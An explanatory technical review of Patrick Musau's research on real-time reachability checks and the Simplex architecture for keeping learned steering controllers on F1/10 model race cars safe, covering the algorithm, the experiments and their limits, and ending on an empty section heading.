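# Patrick Musau's work on real-time reachability for the safety of learned driving controllers

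## The problem and the algorithm Musau started from, 2014 to 2016

Real-time reachability checks the safety of a moving machine while it runs. Many times a second, a program computes every state the machine could reach over the next second or so. If any of those states involves a collision, a simpler controller takes over. In 2022, Patrick Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt University added such a check to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale autonomous race car, to catch mistakes by its learned controllers, which were trained with machine learning to turn camera or laser readings into steering commands.

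Musau earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Vanderbilt that same year, in Taylor Johnson's group. Johnson had developed the algorithm behind the check by 2014 with Stanley Bak, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha. They tested it on a model of a balancing pendulum. Bak later served on Musau's doctoral committee.

Musau opens his dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), by conceding that nobody can realistically expect to verify the whole of an autonomous system. A safety argument has to cover everything that could go wrong, but that list may be infinite and engineers have limited time. Simulation covers only the scenarios that someone thought to run. Model checking explores every state of a finite model, but the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. Learned controllers make safety even harder to establish because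 their inner workings are opaque and most assurance methods work poorly on them.

So proof at design time needs to be supplemented by a check that runs during operation. Musau proposes one that looks only at the effects of the learned controller's commands, not at the controller itself. If a neural network chooses to steer left, the check computes where the car can end up, and nobody has to explain the network's choice.

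### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and others had been applying since at least 1999, makes use of such a computation. It pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler fallback controller and adds a rule for switching between them. This is like a driving lesson in a car with two sets of pedals, where the learner drives and the instructor watches and brakes when things look bad. For the lesson to be safe, the instructor has to step in early enough and drive well enough to avoid a crash.

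A formal guarantee needs the same two things, a verified switching rule and a verified fallback. Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, put both into their definition of the architecture. The requirement has not softened since: Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) still define the fallback as a simple controller with a formal verification behind it. (The fallback on Musau's race cars never had one, as the authors acknowledge.)

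A switching rule can keep a system safe by always leaving the fallback controller in charge. "Safe design is easy!" write Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) in the slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*. The hard part is avoiding conservatism, which means letting the untrusted controller drive whenever it safely can. In their account, the best possible rule predicts the next state under the current command and then checks whether the fallback could still recover from there.

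The slides describe the problems with earlier attempts to compute the recoverable states in advance. One method is to lay a grid over all possible states and simulate the fallback from each grid point. With 11 state variables and 100 divisions for each, this requires $10^{22}$ simulations, which would take 317 million years at a microsecond each. Finishing in an hour would allow only about seven divisions per variable, so an angle would be represented in steps of 51 degrees. The real state may also fall between two grid points.

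Another way, for systems with linear equations, is to solve an optimisation problem that yields an ellipsoid of provably recoverable states. The ellipsoid leaves out states from which the fallback could recover only by pushing its motors to their limits. It also fits a region with corners badly, and the fit gets worse as the number of variables grows. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of 2.55, while the box around it has a volume of 1,024.

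A third option is to compute reachable sets before deployment and store them, but accuracy and storage size are both problems. One nine-variable biological model produced 3 megabytes of output for ten time steps.

### Reachable sets and over-approximation

A reachable set contains every state a system can reach within a given time, from given starting states, under any disturbance and parameter value the model allows. For a car, a state might consist of position, heading and speed. Each simulation traces only one path through these states, so even a thousand simulations leave out states that the reachable set includes.

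Programs can rarely compute the reachable set exactly. Musau notes that even for linear systems, this is possible only when the matrices in the equations have a particular structure. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger.

Let $R$ be the true reachable set, $\hat{R}$ the computed one and $U$ the set of unsafe states. Since $R \subseteq \hat{R}$, $R$ cannot intersect $U$ if $\hat{R}$ does not, so a "safe" verdict can be trusted. An "unsafe" verdict can be wrong. For example, if a car can get at most 2.0 metres ahead in the next second but the computed set extends to 2.3, a cone at 2.5 metres is correctly judged safe, while a cone at 2.2 metres produces an "unsafe" verdict even though the car cannot touch it. The second cone lies in the part of $\hat{R}$ that the car cannot reach, which the computation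 cannot distinguish from the rest.

The safety check applies only to the model of the car. If the tyres slip in a way the equations leave out, the real car can leave the computed set even though that set contains every path of the model car, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that the real car is safe.

In a Simplex design, a false alarm reduces performance because the slower fallback controller drives for a while unnecessarily. Unless the fallback has been proven safe, the handover could in principle also cause a crash that the learned controller would have avoided.

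### Lifting the faces of a box

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) moved the reachability computation from the design stage onto the running machine in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, a paper for a symposium held in December 2014. At run time, the program can start from the current state instead of a huge region of possible states, and it only has to look a short way ahead. However, it must finish the computation before the next control decision.

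The details below come from the 2016 journal version, which the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) reprints. The method adapts mixed face lifting, a technique that Thao Dang developed around 2000. Mixed face lifting represents the set of possible states as a box with one dimension per state variable. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, a lower and an upper one for each variable, and the computation consists of pushing these faces outward far enough that no state can leave the box.

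The user supplies one ingredient, a function that takes any box and returns the smallest and largest rate of change of each variable inside it. Nobody has to solve the differential equations, which is usually much harder than bounding them, and the equations may be nonlinear as long as the rates stay finite. One step then goes like this:

1. For each face, find the greatest outward speed along it and multiply by the desired time step. The result is the width of a strip next to the face, the region the face may sweep through.
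2. Bound the speed again, this time over the whole strip, since states may move faster there than on the face. If the speed has doubled, or if a face that was moving inward now has outward motion in its strip, rebuild the strips and repeat the check.
3. Work out the shortest time in which any face could cross its strip. Until then no state can have got past a strip, so the speed bounds hold.
4. Advance every face by its bound multiplied by that time. This gives the next box.

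The program repeats the step until it has covered the look-ahead time, which is how far ahead it computes the reachable set. For each pair of consecutive boxes, it also tests their convex hull, roughly the shape enclosed by a sheet stretched tightly around both, so that it doesn't miss a collision between the two snapshots. It runs these tests as it computes the boxes and never stores the full series.

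If computing time remains after a pass, the program halves the desired step and starts over. Shorter steps make thinner strips, in which the worst-case speed is closer to the true speed. With a look-ahead of 1 second and a first step of 0.1 seconds, the first four passes produce 10, 20, 40 and 80 boxes. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, so the fourth takes more than half of the total time for all four.

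These counts are nominal. The rule about doubled speeds in item 2 guarantees only that each step covers at least half the desired time, so the first pass can take up to 20 boxes.

A small example shows the effect of the extra passes. A single quantity starts at exactly 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size, so its true value after one second is $e$, about 2.718. With a desired step of 0.1 seconds, the first strip above the upper face is 0.1 wide. The speed at the far edge of the strip is 1.1, so a state could cross it in 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091 seconds. The algorithm advances time by that much and moves the face to 1.1. Eleven such steps cover the full second and give an upper limit of $1.1^{11}$, or about 2.853.

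| Desired step (seconds) | Nominal boxes | Most boxes possible | Boxes in the example | Upper limit after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 2.853 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 40 | 21 | 2.786 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 80 | 41 | 2.752 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 160 | 81 | 2.735 |

The excess over the true value roughly halves with each pass, from 0.135 to 0.017, and the limit never drops below 2.718. Every completed pass gives a valid over-approximation, so the program can stop at any deadline and use the last pass it finished, or stop early once a pass shows the command is safe. More computing time removes false alarms, but a "safe" verdict is sound even after the first pass.

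Boxes can approximate the true set poorly. When the set is thin and slanted, the box around it includes a lot of empty space, which the next step has to carry forward, so the error accumulates over long horizons. Johnson, Bak and colleagues accepted this because they needed only short look-ahead times and because boxes are fast to compute. The work per step normally grows in proportion to the number of variables. The program also uses no recursion, dynamic memory or libraries beyond the C standard library, which let them run it on ARM processors and on the 8-bit chip of an Arduino board. This was the first time anyone had run a reachability computation of this kind in real time on embedded hardware.

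The algorithm had no fixed worst-case running time for a result of given precision. Many safety-critical systems require such a bound, and Lübke and Schupp (2021) set out to provide one in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*.

### The recoverability test of 2014

The boxes alone show only that the car won't collide in the next second or so. A car driving at full speed towards a wall 1.1 seconds away would pass this check. The 2014 design fixed this by bringing back the ellipsoid.

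For a linear system, the optimisation produces a fallback controller and a matrix $P$ such that $x^T P x$, where $x$ is the state, keeps falling while the fallback is in control. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function. The ellipsoid is the set of states where $x^T P x < 1$, and the optimisation ensures that it contains no unsafe state. Because $x^T P x$ keeps falling, a system that is inside the ellipsoid when the fallback takes over stays inside, and therefore safe, for as long as the fallback is in control.

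The switching rule lets the system leave the ellipsoid, provided it can be brought back. Let $\delta$ be the time until the next control decision and $\alpha$ some period allowed for recovery. The untrusted controller may keep driving if the reachable sets satisfy three conditions:

1. Under the untrusted controller, no unsafe state is reachable before time $\delta$.
2. If the fallback takes over at $\delta$, no unsafe state is reachable during the following period $\alpha$.
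3. At time $\delta + \alpha$, every reachable state lies inside the ellipsoid.

The proof has three cases, in which an accident happens before $\delta$, between $\delta$ and $\delta + \alpha$, or later. The first two conditions exclude the first two cases, and the third lets the stability proof exclude the last. A computation over a fraction of a second thus gives a guarantee without a time limit. When the test fails, the fallback takes over in a state from which the previous round's test already showed it could recover. Over-approximation does not invalidate the proof, since it can only make the conditions harder to meet.

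On the pendulum, Bak and colleagues report that the untrusted controller could operate in a region 227% larger than the ellipsoid method alone allowed, while the 2016 abstract describes the region as "over twice as large". Read literally, 227% larger means more than three times the size, so one of the two wordings is probably loose. Either way, the gain was close to the best possible improvement, which was estimated from simulations at 247% in the 2014 slides.

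The pendulum was a favourable case, with only four state variables and equations that are linear apart from the limits on its motor. A car's steering equations are nonlinear. The box computation also works for nonlinear systems, but the optimisation used to find the ellipsoid generally does not. Musau used the box computation on the race car without the recoverability test, so the switching rule there checks only where the current command leads.

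## The first system on a model race car, early 2022

In early 2022, *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, applied the box computation used on the pendulum to a model race car. The car had to avoid the walls of a track and any traffic cones on it while an unverified learned controller steered. Before a run began, the check already had a map with the position of every wall and cone.

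### The car and its equations

The F1/10 is a converted radio-controlled car with a laser scanner, a stereo camera, motion sensors and a small onboard computer, the Nvidia Jetson TX2. Matthew O'Kelly and others designed it as a cheap stand-in for a full-size autonomous vehicle. A simulator reproduces the car and its sensors.

To compute reachable sets, the program needs equations for the car's motion. Musau and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores the forces on the tyres. Its four state variables are the position $(x, y)$, the heading $\theta$ and the speed $v$:

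$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot{v} = -c_a v + c_a c_m (u - c_h)$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $u$ is the throttle and $l_f + l_r$ is the wheelbase, 0.45 metres. The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it points. In the third, the car turns faster at higher speed or at a larger steering angle. In the fourth, its speed settles towards $c_m(u - c_h)$ at a rate set by $c_a$.

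The team fitted the constants $c_a$, $c_m$ and $c_h$ to driving data separately for the simulated and real cars. With the fitted values, the simulated car takes 0.51 seconds to complete about 63% of any change in speed, and the real car takes 0.34 seconds. The mean squared error in validation was 0.003 for the simulated car and 0.000675 for the real one. At speeds below 5 metres per second, the model usually matches a car's motion well, and the experiments never went above 1.5 metres per second.

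The dissertation also gives a fuller version of the equations with a slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. Musau sets this angle to zero, reasoning that it is fairly small at low speeds, but in the dissertation's formula it depends on the steering and not on the speed. With 20 degrees of steering, the slip angle is about 10 degrees, and leaving it out at 1 metre per second shifts the predicted centre of mass sideways by about 15 centimetres after one second. The simplified equations are still exact for the midpoint of the rear axle, so the error disappears if $x$ and $y$ refer to that point.

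### Four learned controllers

Each learned controller chose only the steering angle, while a separate throttle control kept the speed constant. The team trained all four for a speed of 1 metre per second, on a simulated track without cones.

Two of the controllers learned by imitation, from recordings of a conventional program that followed a path down the middle of the track. The first steers from camera images using DAVE-2, an image-processing network that Mariusz Bojarski and others had used to drive a full-size Lincoln. This controller has about 1.6 million parameters. The second steers from nine distances measured by laser in fixed directions between hard left and hard right. It has two layers of 64 neurons each and fewer than 5,000 parameters.

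The other two controllers learned by trial and error, with a reward for progress around the track. One was trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also encourages varied actions. Its network has the same structure as the small imitation network. The other was trained with augmented random search, which makes random changes to a controller's weights and moves towards the changes that earn more reward. That controller is a single matrix that turns 271 laser distances into a steering angle. Because the reward measured only progress, both controllers could earn more of it by cutting corners.

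### One control cycle

The car makes a new control decision every 50 milliseconds:

1. The learned controller reads its sensor and proposes a steering angle.
2. The check takes the car's current state and computes boxes for the next second, with steering and throttle held at their current values. The first pass uses steps of 0.1 seconds.
3. The check compares each box with a box around each cone and with small boxes around closely spaced points along the walls. If any of them overlap, the pass ends immediately.
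4. While time remains, the check repeats the computation with shorter steps to weed out false alarms. It stops if it predicts that the next pass would exceed the computing budget, usually 25 milliseconds.
5. If the check still finds a possible collision, the fallback controller drives. Otherwise the learned controller does.

The look-ahead time of 1 second came from measurements of how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

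The fallback is a gap-following controller called the disparity extender, which Nathan Otterness described in 2019. It detects sudden jumps between neighbouring laser distances, which mark the edges of obstacles. It widens each obstacle on the scan to allow for the car's width, then steers towards the farthest point still open. Musau and colleagues chose it because it is simple and good at avoiding obstacles. Musau reports on a project page, *Research Summary*, that the algorithm completed 21 laps without a collision in a separate five-minute trial.

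After a handover, the learned controller regains control only once its proposals have been consistently safe for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. This stops the car from switching rapidly between controllers, which could make it unstable. It also means that each false alarm stops the learned controller from driving for at least 1.25 seconds. One lap of the team's real track is 13.08 metres, so at 1 metre per second, eleven evenly spaced alarms per lap would keep the learned controller from driving at all.

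Holding the command fixed makes such alarms more likely. Suppose the car travels at 1 metre per second and the learned controller commands 20 degrees of steering. The heading then changes at $\tan(20°)/0.45$, or about 0.81 radians per second. After one second the car has turned 46 degrees and moved 0.89 metres forward and 0.38 metres sideways. On a track 0.9 metres wide, a car that started in the middle would have its centre 7 centimetres from the wall, which is less than half the car's width, so the check reports danger. But the learned controller would have issued 19 more commands during that second, and might have straightened the wheels after the third.

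The assumption can also make a dangerous situation look safe. A "safe" verdict applies to a path that the car may leave 50 milliseconds later, when the learned controller changes the steering. The next check examines the new command, but by then the unverified fallback may be unable to avoid a crash.

### The simulated runs

The team simulated the four learned controllers at three speeds, with and without six randomly placed cones, and with computing budgets of 10 and 25 milliseconds. They ran each of the 48 combinations 30 times, for up to a minute each time, making 1,440 runs.

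The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs, or 6.5%. Of these crashes, 53 happened in the 240 runs that used the two imitation controllers at 1.5 metres per second, a crash rate of 22%, against 3.3% in the other 1,200 runs. The team eliminated these crashes in later runs by using a longer look-ahead time. They had based the original value on the real car's stopping times, and they explain that friction in the simulator is different.

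The next table gives the average share of the time that each learned controller was in charge.

| Learned controller | Cones | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera imitation | No | 94% | 79% | 53% |
| Camera imitation | Yes | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser imitation | No | 99% | 95% | 44% |
| Laser imitation | Yes | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Soft actor-critic | No | 50% | 11% | 9% |
| Soft actor-critic | Yes | 43% | 13% | 9% |
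| Augmented random search | No | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| Augmented random search | Yes | 67% | 46% | 27% |

The shares fall as speed increases, partly because the boxes for one second reach further along the track. The soft actor-critic controller drove very little even without cones. It had learned to lap as fast as possible and was often aggressive in turns, so the walls alone triggered the alarm.

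Musau and colleagues describe the result as a "93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behavior". This figure also counts runs in which the learned controller would not have crashed even without the check. They report no runs with the learned controller unprotected or with the fallback alone, so the experiment cannot show how many crashes the check prevented or whether the car would have been safer with the fallback driving all the time.

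The closest thing to a baseline is in a companion paper from the same conference, *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*. Hamilton, Musau and colleagues tested unprotected networks with the same structure as the laser imitation and soft actor-critic controllers, running each network 30 times in simulation in each setting. These may not be the same trained networks, and the cones may have been in different places.

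The unprotected imitation network crashed every time it drove at 1 metre per second with cones on the track. With the check running, there were only 40 crashes in the whole experiment, excluding the group of runs at 1.5 metres per second. If the two imitation networks behave alike, the check and the fallback together must have prevented some crashes.

The soft actor-critic network, by contrast, completed all 30 unprotected runs without a collision at 1 metre per second with no cones. With the reachability check on, it controlled the car only 11% of the time in that setting. Most of the check's alarms were probably unnecessary, in that the network would have avoided a collision on its own.

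(The simulated speeds in the companion paper need some caution. At a nominal 1 metre per second, the imitation network covered about 121 metres in a minute, twice what that speed allows.)

### The real car

On the real car, the team ran each learned controller at 0.5 and 1 metre per second with both computing budgets, five times per combination, for 80 runs in all. They left out the cones because the laboratory was too small. They also moved the learned controllers to a separate computer because the camera network would have used too much of the Jetson's capacity.

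The car never crashed, but the learned controllers drove only about 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the combination, so the result is mostly evidence about the gap follower. The camera controller drove about 10% of the time, down from 79% in simulation at 1 metre per second without cones.

The team gives two reasons. One is the move from simulation to reality, where sensors are noisier and surroundings differ from those in training. The simulated walls were smooth and solid, while the real ones were stacked lengths of flexible vinyl duct, with ridges and occasional gaps. The other, which they call the main reason, is the track's width. The simulated track was at least 2 metres wide everywhere, but most of the real one was less than 1 metre wide, so the one-second boxes often touched a wall.

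The companion paper supports the second explanation. Hamilton and colleagues also tested their unprotected networks on a real track with a 13.08-metre lap, running each one ten times for up to a minute. The imitation network never touched a wall. The soft actor-critic network brushed the side about five times per run but never drove straight into it. With the check running, controllers of the same two types were in control between 10% and 26% of the time, even though similar networks could get around such a track without it.

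Two other networks in the companion paper still failed when moved from simulation to the real car, hitting the wall before finishing the first turn in all ten runs. One had learned through an older reinforcement learning method. The other had learned by imitation on three simulated tracks instead of one, and Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the extra simulated data made it overfit to the simulator.

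The 80 runs without a crash are weaker evidence for the check than they appear, because some of the learned controllers might not have crashed without it.

### Timing

The team also measured how long each check took, because a late check is of little use to a moving car. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across controllers and speeds. The "longest check" column shows the time of the slowest check in each run, averaged over the runs. The laptop figures come from simulated runs without cones.

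| Computer | Budget | Mean time | Longest check | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 4.7–5.6 ms | 10.9–24.5 ms | 0.46–1.74% |
| Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 8.9–10.9 ms | 24.4–31.6 ms | 0–0.07% |
| Laptop | 10 ms | 6.4–7.0 ms | 10.7–20.1 ms | 0.12–0.96% |
| Laptop | 25 ms | 14.2–15.4 ms | 27.8–34.3 ms | 1.9–4.7% |

A missed deadline means that a check exceeded its allotted computing time, which doesn't necessarily delay the next steering command. At 20 checks per second, a rate of 1.74% is about one missed deadline every three seconds, and a rate of 0.07% is less than one per minute.

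Overruns happen because the check must finish a pass before it can give a sound verdict, and the predicted duration of that pass can be wrong. Musau and colleagues set the prediction to fit in as many passes as possible, at the risk of an occasional overrun. They also used ordinary Linux, which may pause the check to run another program. A real-time operating system would let them give the check priority and enforce its deadlines. The laptop missed more deadlines with the larger budget because it was also running the simulator, and a longer check was more likely to be interrupted.

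Some checks on the Jetson probably ran well over their time budget. With the camera controller at 1 metre per second and a 25-millisecond budget, the slowest check in each of five runs averaged 31.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.8. Most likely, the slowest check took about 24 milliseconds in four runs and more than 60 in the other, longer than the whole 50-millisecond control period. The team considered deriving a worst-case time prohibitively difficult on this software and did not do so.

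The Jetson's mean times are shorter than those of the much more powerful laptop because the Jetson runs raised more alarms. A pass that finds a possible collision stops early, while a clear pass covers the full second. On the real track, the check often stopped early, halved its step and stopped early again, until the step became too small for reliable arithmetic.

### Why the alarms were so frequent

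The larger of the two computing budgets let the learned controllers drive only slightly more. Their average share of the driving, across controllers and speeds, rose from 56.6% to 57.3% in simulation without cones and from 15.5% to 17.7% on the real car. Extra passes tighten the boxes, so if loose boxes had caused the alarms, the share should have risen much more.

So the over-approximation probably explains few of the alarms. The assumption that the command stays fixed for a second is a more likely cause, at least for controllers that could have driven safely alone. Musau and colleagues call this assumption "quite conservative" and propose closed-loop reachability as a remedy, in which the program would work out how the learned controller responds as the car moves.

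To do that, the program has to predict what the sensors would read in each future state. For a laser scanner, it could estimate the distances to the walls from the map. The camera controller is harder because the program would need to generate the images the camera would capture from places the car has not yet reached. The team did not know how to do this in a way that gives a useful reachable set.

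## Opponent cars, uncertainty and the missing guarantee, 2022 to 2026

Unlike walls and cones, other cars move. A few months after the first study, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) added opponent cars to the track in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. They also ran each controller without protection, giving them the baseline the first study lacked.

### How an opponent enters the check

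To predict a collision, the check needs to know where an opponent could be over the next second. That depends on steering commands the opponent has not yet given. The team assumed that every opponent keeps its current velocity:

$$\dot{x} = v_x, \qquad \dot{y} = v_y$$

The program puts a box around the opponent and moves it along this straight line. The area it covers is the opponent's reachable set, which then counts as one more obstacle. With $O$ for the walls and cones and $R_i$ for the reachable set of opponent $i$ over the look-ahead time, the unsafe set is

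$$\Lambda = O \cup \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

A command passes if the car's own reachable set does not intersect $\Lambda$. The team assumed that the car knows each opponent's position and velocity.

A "safe" verdict is weaker for an opponent than for a wall, because the computed set covers the positions of an opponent that never turns or brakes, and real opponents do both. If an opponent travelling at 0.5 metres per second steers at 20 degrees, after one second it is about 10 centimetres to the side of its predicted position. At 1.5 metres per second the error is about 80 centimetres. Musau and colleagues say that this model of the opponent works well at low speeds and that faster racing would need a better one. The program could allow for every steering angle the opponent might choose, but the larger set would cause more alarms.

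The definition can also raise false alarms, because it uses the positions each car passes through but not the times. Suppose a car at 1 metre per second follows an opponent at 0.5 metres per second, with a gap of 0.8 metres. After one second the gap is still 0.3 metres, but the follower's front bumper has passed the point where the opponent's rear bumper started, so the two sets overlap and the command fails.

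### Collisions with and without the check

The team tested one learned controller and two others in simulation. The learned one was a camera network of the same design as in the first study. The others were a conventional path tracker, which follows the centre line of the track, and the gap-following disparity extender. Each controller drove at three speeds, with and without cones, and with two or three cars on the track. The opponent cars used the disparity extender at 0.5 metres per second. The team did five one-minute runs in each of the 36 settings without the Simplex architecture, then repeated all 180 runs with it.

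The fallback was a cautious version of the same gap follower. It drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre.

| Controller | Cars on the track | Collisions without Simplex | Collisions with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 2 | 13 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 |
| Path tracker | 3 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Camera network | 2 | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
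| Camera network | 3 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gap follower | 2 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Gap follower | 3 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | | 81 of 180 | 22 of 180 |

The share of runs with a collision fell from 45% to 12%, which is much stronger evidence for the design than anything in the first study. The path tracker improved most because, without protection, it drives into any cone on its path.

The remaining collisions have an odd pattern. All 22 happened with two cars on the track and none with three, although three cars should make driving harder. (The paper's tables label this column "Opponents", but a footnote gives two or three as the total number of vehicles.)

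The gap follower crashed ten times with Simplex and six times without it. All ten collisions with Simplex came with two cars at 0.5 metres per second, where it crashed in every run with Simplex and in none without. In those runs, the share of its commands that the check classified as safe also dropped, from about 88% to 18%. In its other 50 runs, collisions fell from six to zero with Simplex. Musau and colleagues write that collisions "meaningfully decreased" for both the gap follower and the camera network, but their table shows an increase for the gap follower, which they do not explain.

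The unprotected gap follower crashed in 6 of 60 runs, half as many as the protected camera network. On these figures, replacing the camera network with an ordinary gap follower would have prevented more collisions than protecting it did. The team did not report results for the slower fallback driving the whole time.

The unprotected runs also show that the share of commands judged safe reflects how close a controller drives to obstacles more than how often it hits them. At 0.5 metres per second with cones, the check judged 97% of the path tracker's commands safe, yet the car crashed in all ten runs. At 1 metre per second with cones, it judged only 64% to 71% of the gap follower's commands safe, but the car never crashed. The gap follower steers towards the largest opening, which often takes it close to walls and other cars. The path tracker stays in the middle of the track, where nothing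 triggers an alarm until a cone appears ahead.

### Uncertain parameters and positions

Until then, the check had used exact values for the fitted constants in the car's equations. In more than 6,000 further one-minute runs, the team replaced these values with intervals. For example, the acceleration constant of 1.96 might become the interval from 1.8 to 2.1. They also allowed for disturbances to the car's speed and heading, such as friction. The box method can handle both because it already works with ranges.

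In some runs, the simulator gave the check the car's exact position. In others, the check used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the car's position and heading and refines them with sensor readings. With the filter, the check had to cover every guess, so it started from a larger set of possible positions and headings.

The table gives the share of time the camera network was in control and the median total area of the boxes for one check. Overlapping boxes count more than once, so only the relative growth of the area is meaningful.

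| Parameter uncertainty | Network's share, exact position | Box area, exact position | Network's share, estimated position | Box area, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10.2 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.5 | 73% | 16.2 |
| 20% | 63% | 14.6 | 58% | 23.5 |
| 30% | 45% | 24.1 | 42% | 34.4 |
| 35% | 39% | 30.8 | 33% | 40.5 |
| 40% | 37% | 39.4 | 18% | 591.9 |
| 45% | 38% | 47.7 | 2% | 2,443.2 |

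With exact positions, uncertainty of up to 10% barely reduced the network's share, even though the boxes covered more than twice the area. Beyond 15%, the share fell quickly.

With exact positions, the growth in area is closer to quadratic than to exponential, the term Musau and colleagues use. Exponential growth would multiply the area by the same factor at each 5% step, but the factor falls from 1.7 at the first step to 1.2 at the last. The square root of the area rises almost evenly, from 1.7 to 6.9, as expected if both sides of each box lengthen in proportion to the uncertainty. Wider intervals are far more manageable with quadratic growth than with exponential growth.

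With estimated positions, the area grows smoothly up to 35% uncertainty and then jumps about fifteenfold in a single step. The team report that by 45% the sets had grown 15.5 times faster with estimated positions than with exact ones. That ratio depends entirely on the jump, since at 35% the area had roughly quadrupled with estimated positions and grown more than tenfold with exact ones. They also write that the fallback drove 100% of the time beyond 40% uncertainty, but in their table the network still drove 1.6% of the time at 45%.

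Uncertainty about the opponents' positions and speeds had a smaller effect. It enlarged the opponents' sets considerably, but this mattered only when the cars were close together.

The experiments do not show how wide the intervals should be for a real car. A "safe" verdict is reliable only if the intervals contain the true values, but unnecessarily wide intervals reduce the time the learned controller spends driving. Musau concedes that the intervals were not based on any knowledge of how likely the different values were.

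### Why the whole system has no proof

Musau and colleagues state that the reachability algorithm "possesses provable guarantees" but that the architecture around it does not. They chose not to develop a verified fallback because their subject was the switching rule, and they assumed that the gap follower was safe.

Verifying the gap follower would not have been enough to guarantee safety, because the switching rule does not check whether this fallback can still keep the car safe. The 2014 pendulum design computed what would happen after a handover and required the system to end up in a provably recoverable state. The race car's check predicts only what would happen under the current command, so an alarm may come too late for the gap follower to avoid the obstacle.

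The car may already be in an inevitable collision state, from which every action ends in a crash. In the fitted model of the simulated car, a car moving at 1.5 metres per second rolls about 0.77 metres after its throttle is set for a standstill. If it cannot brake harder than that, and an opponent swerves across the track and stops half a metre ahead with no room to pass, the car will hit it even with a perfect fallback.

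To rule out inevitable collision states, a method has to account for the car's own motion and for changes in its surroundings over an unlimited time. Reachability can handle the motion and the surroundings, but no program can compute boxes forever. Musau and colleagues therefore increased the look-ahead time by an amount they describe as significant but do not specify. In later runs this removed all the collisions, though the fallback also drove much more. A longer look-ahead makes inevitable collision states less likely but cannot exclude them.

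Backward reachability finds these states more directly. It starts from the collision and computes all the earlier states from which no controller could prevent it within a given time. It can also account for the two cars' reactions to each other. Musau considers the lack of such reactions a weakness of the forward method, which treats everywhere the opponent might go as forbidden, as though the car could not watch the opponent and adjust. But backward methods take a lot of computation, so engineers usually run them in advance and store the results in a table. Musau knew of no backward method with strict real-time guarantees and did not test one on the race car.

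Musau names two further limits. The safety argument depends on the Robot Operating System, the software that passes messages between the car's programs, working correctly. The experiments also used machine learning to steer, while most full-size autonomous vehicles use it to perceive their surroundings and leave control to conventional programs. A check on steering commands relies on correct obstacle positions, so it would not catch a perception network's failure to detect a pedestrian.

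### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a way to do without a verified fallback, by checking the fallback's plan every time instead of proving the fallback safe once. Stanley Bak, who had worked on the original real-time algorithm, was a co-author.

In each control period, the untrusted controller proposes a command. The fallback produces a sequence of commands that begins with that command and continues with a recovery, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. A decision module simulates the sequence, or computes its reachable set if there is uncertainty. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.

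If the module accepts the sequence, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If the module rejects the sequence, or the computation takes too long, it carries out the next command of the stored sequence. The system starts with a safe sequence in storage, for instance one that keeps a parked car parked. After the first command of a safe sequence, the remaining commands are still safe, and only another safe sequence can replace them. This proves that every command comes from a safe sequence, whatever mistakes the two controllers make.

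On Musau's car, this rule could also reduce false alarms, because it tests the learned controller's command for only one control period. In the earlier narrow-track example, holding 20 degrees of steering for a full second moved the car 38 centimetres sideways and set off the alarm. If the car straightens its wheels after 50 milliseconds and rolls to a stop, it moves less than 2 centimetres sideways, according to the fitted model of the real car.

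Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation, with groups of robots and with F-16 aircraft whose fallback was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks flew alone. With the architecture, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The architecture let them come within 1,600 feet and so interfered less with their routes.

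This requires more computation while the system runs. For seven robots with uncertain positions or disturbances, the reachability computation took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop, but the robots' equations are linear, which makes the computation much easier. For the aircraft, the team used simulation without uncertainty, which ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. At that speed, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would need more than five seconds to check a 20-second manoeuvre, but the aircraft choose a new command every two seconds. A late check takes control away from the untrusted controller but does not endanger the system.

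The design also needs an accurate model and a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Being stopped is such a state on an empty track, but with opponents present it is safe only if they reliably drive around the stopped car.

### Working out in advance where the fallback can recover

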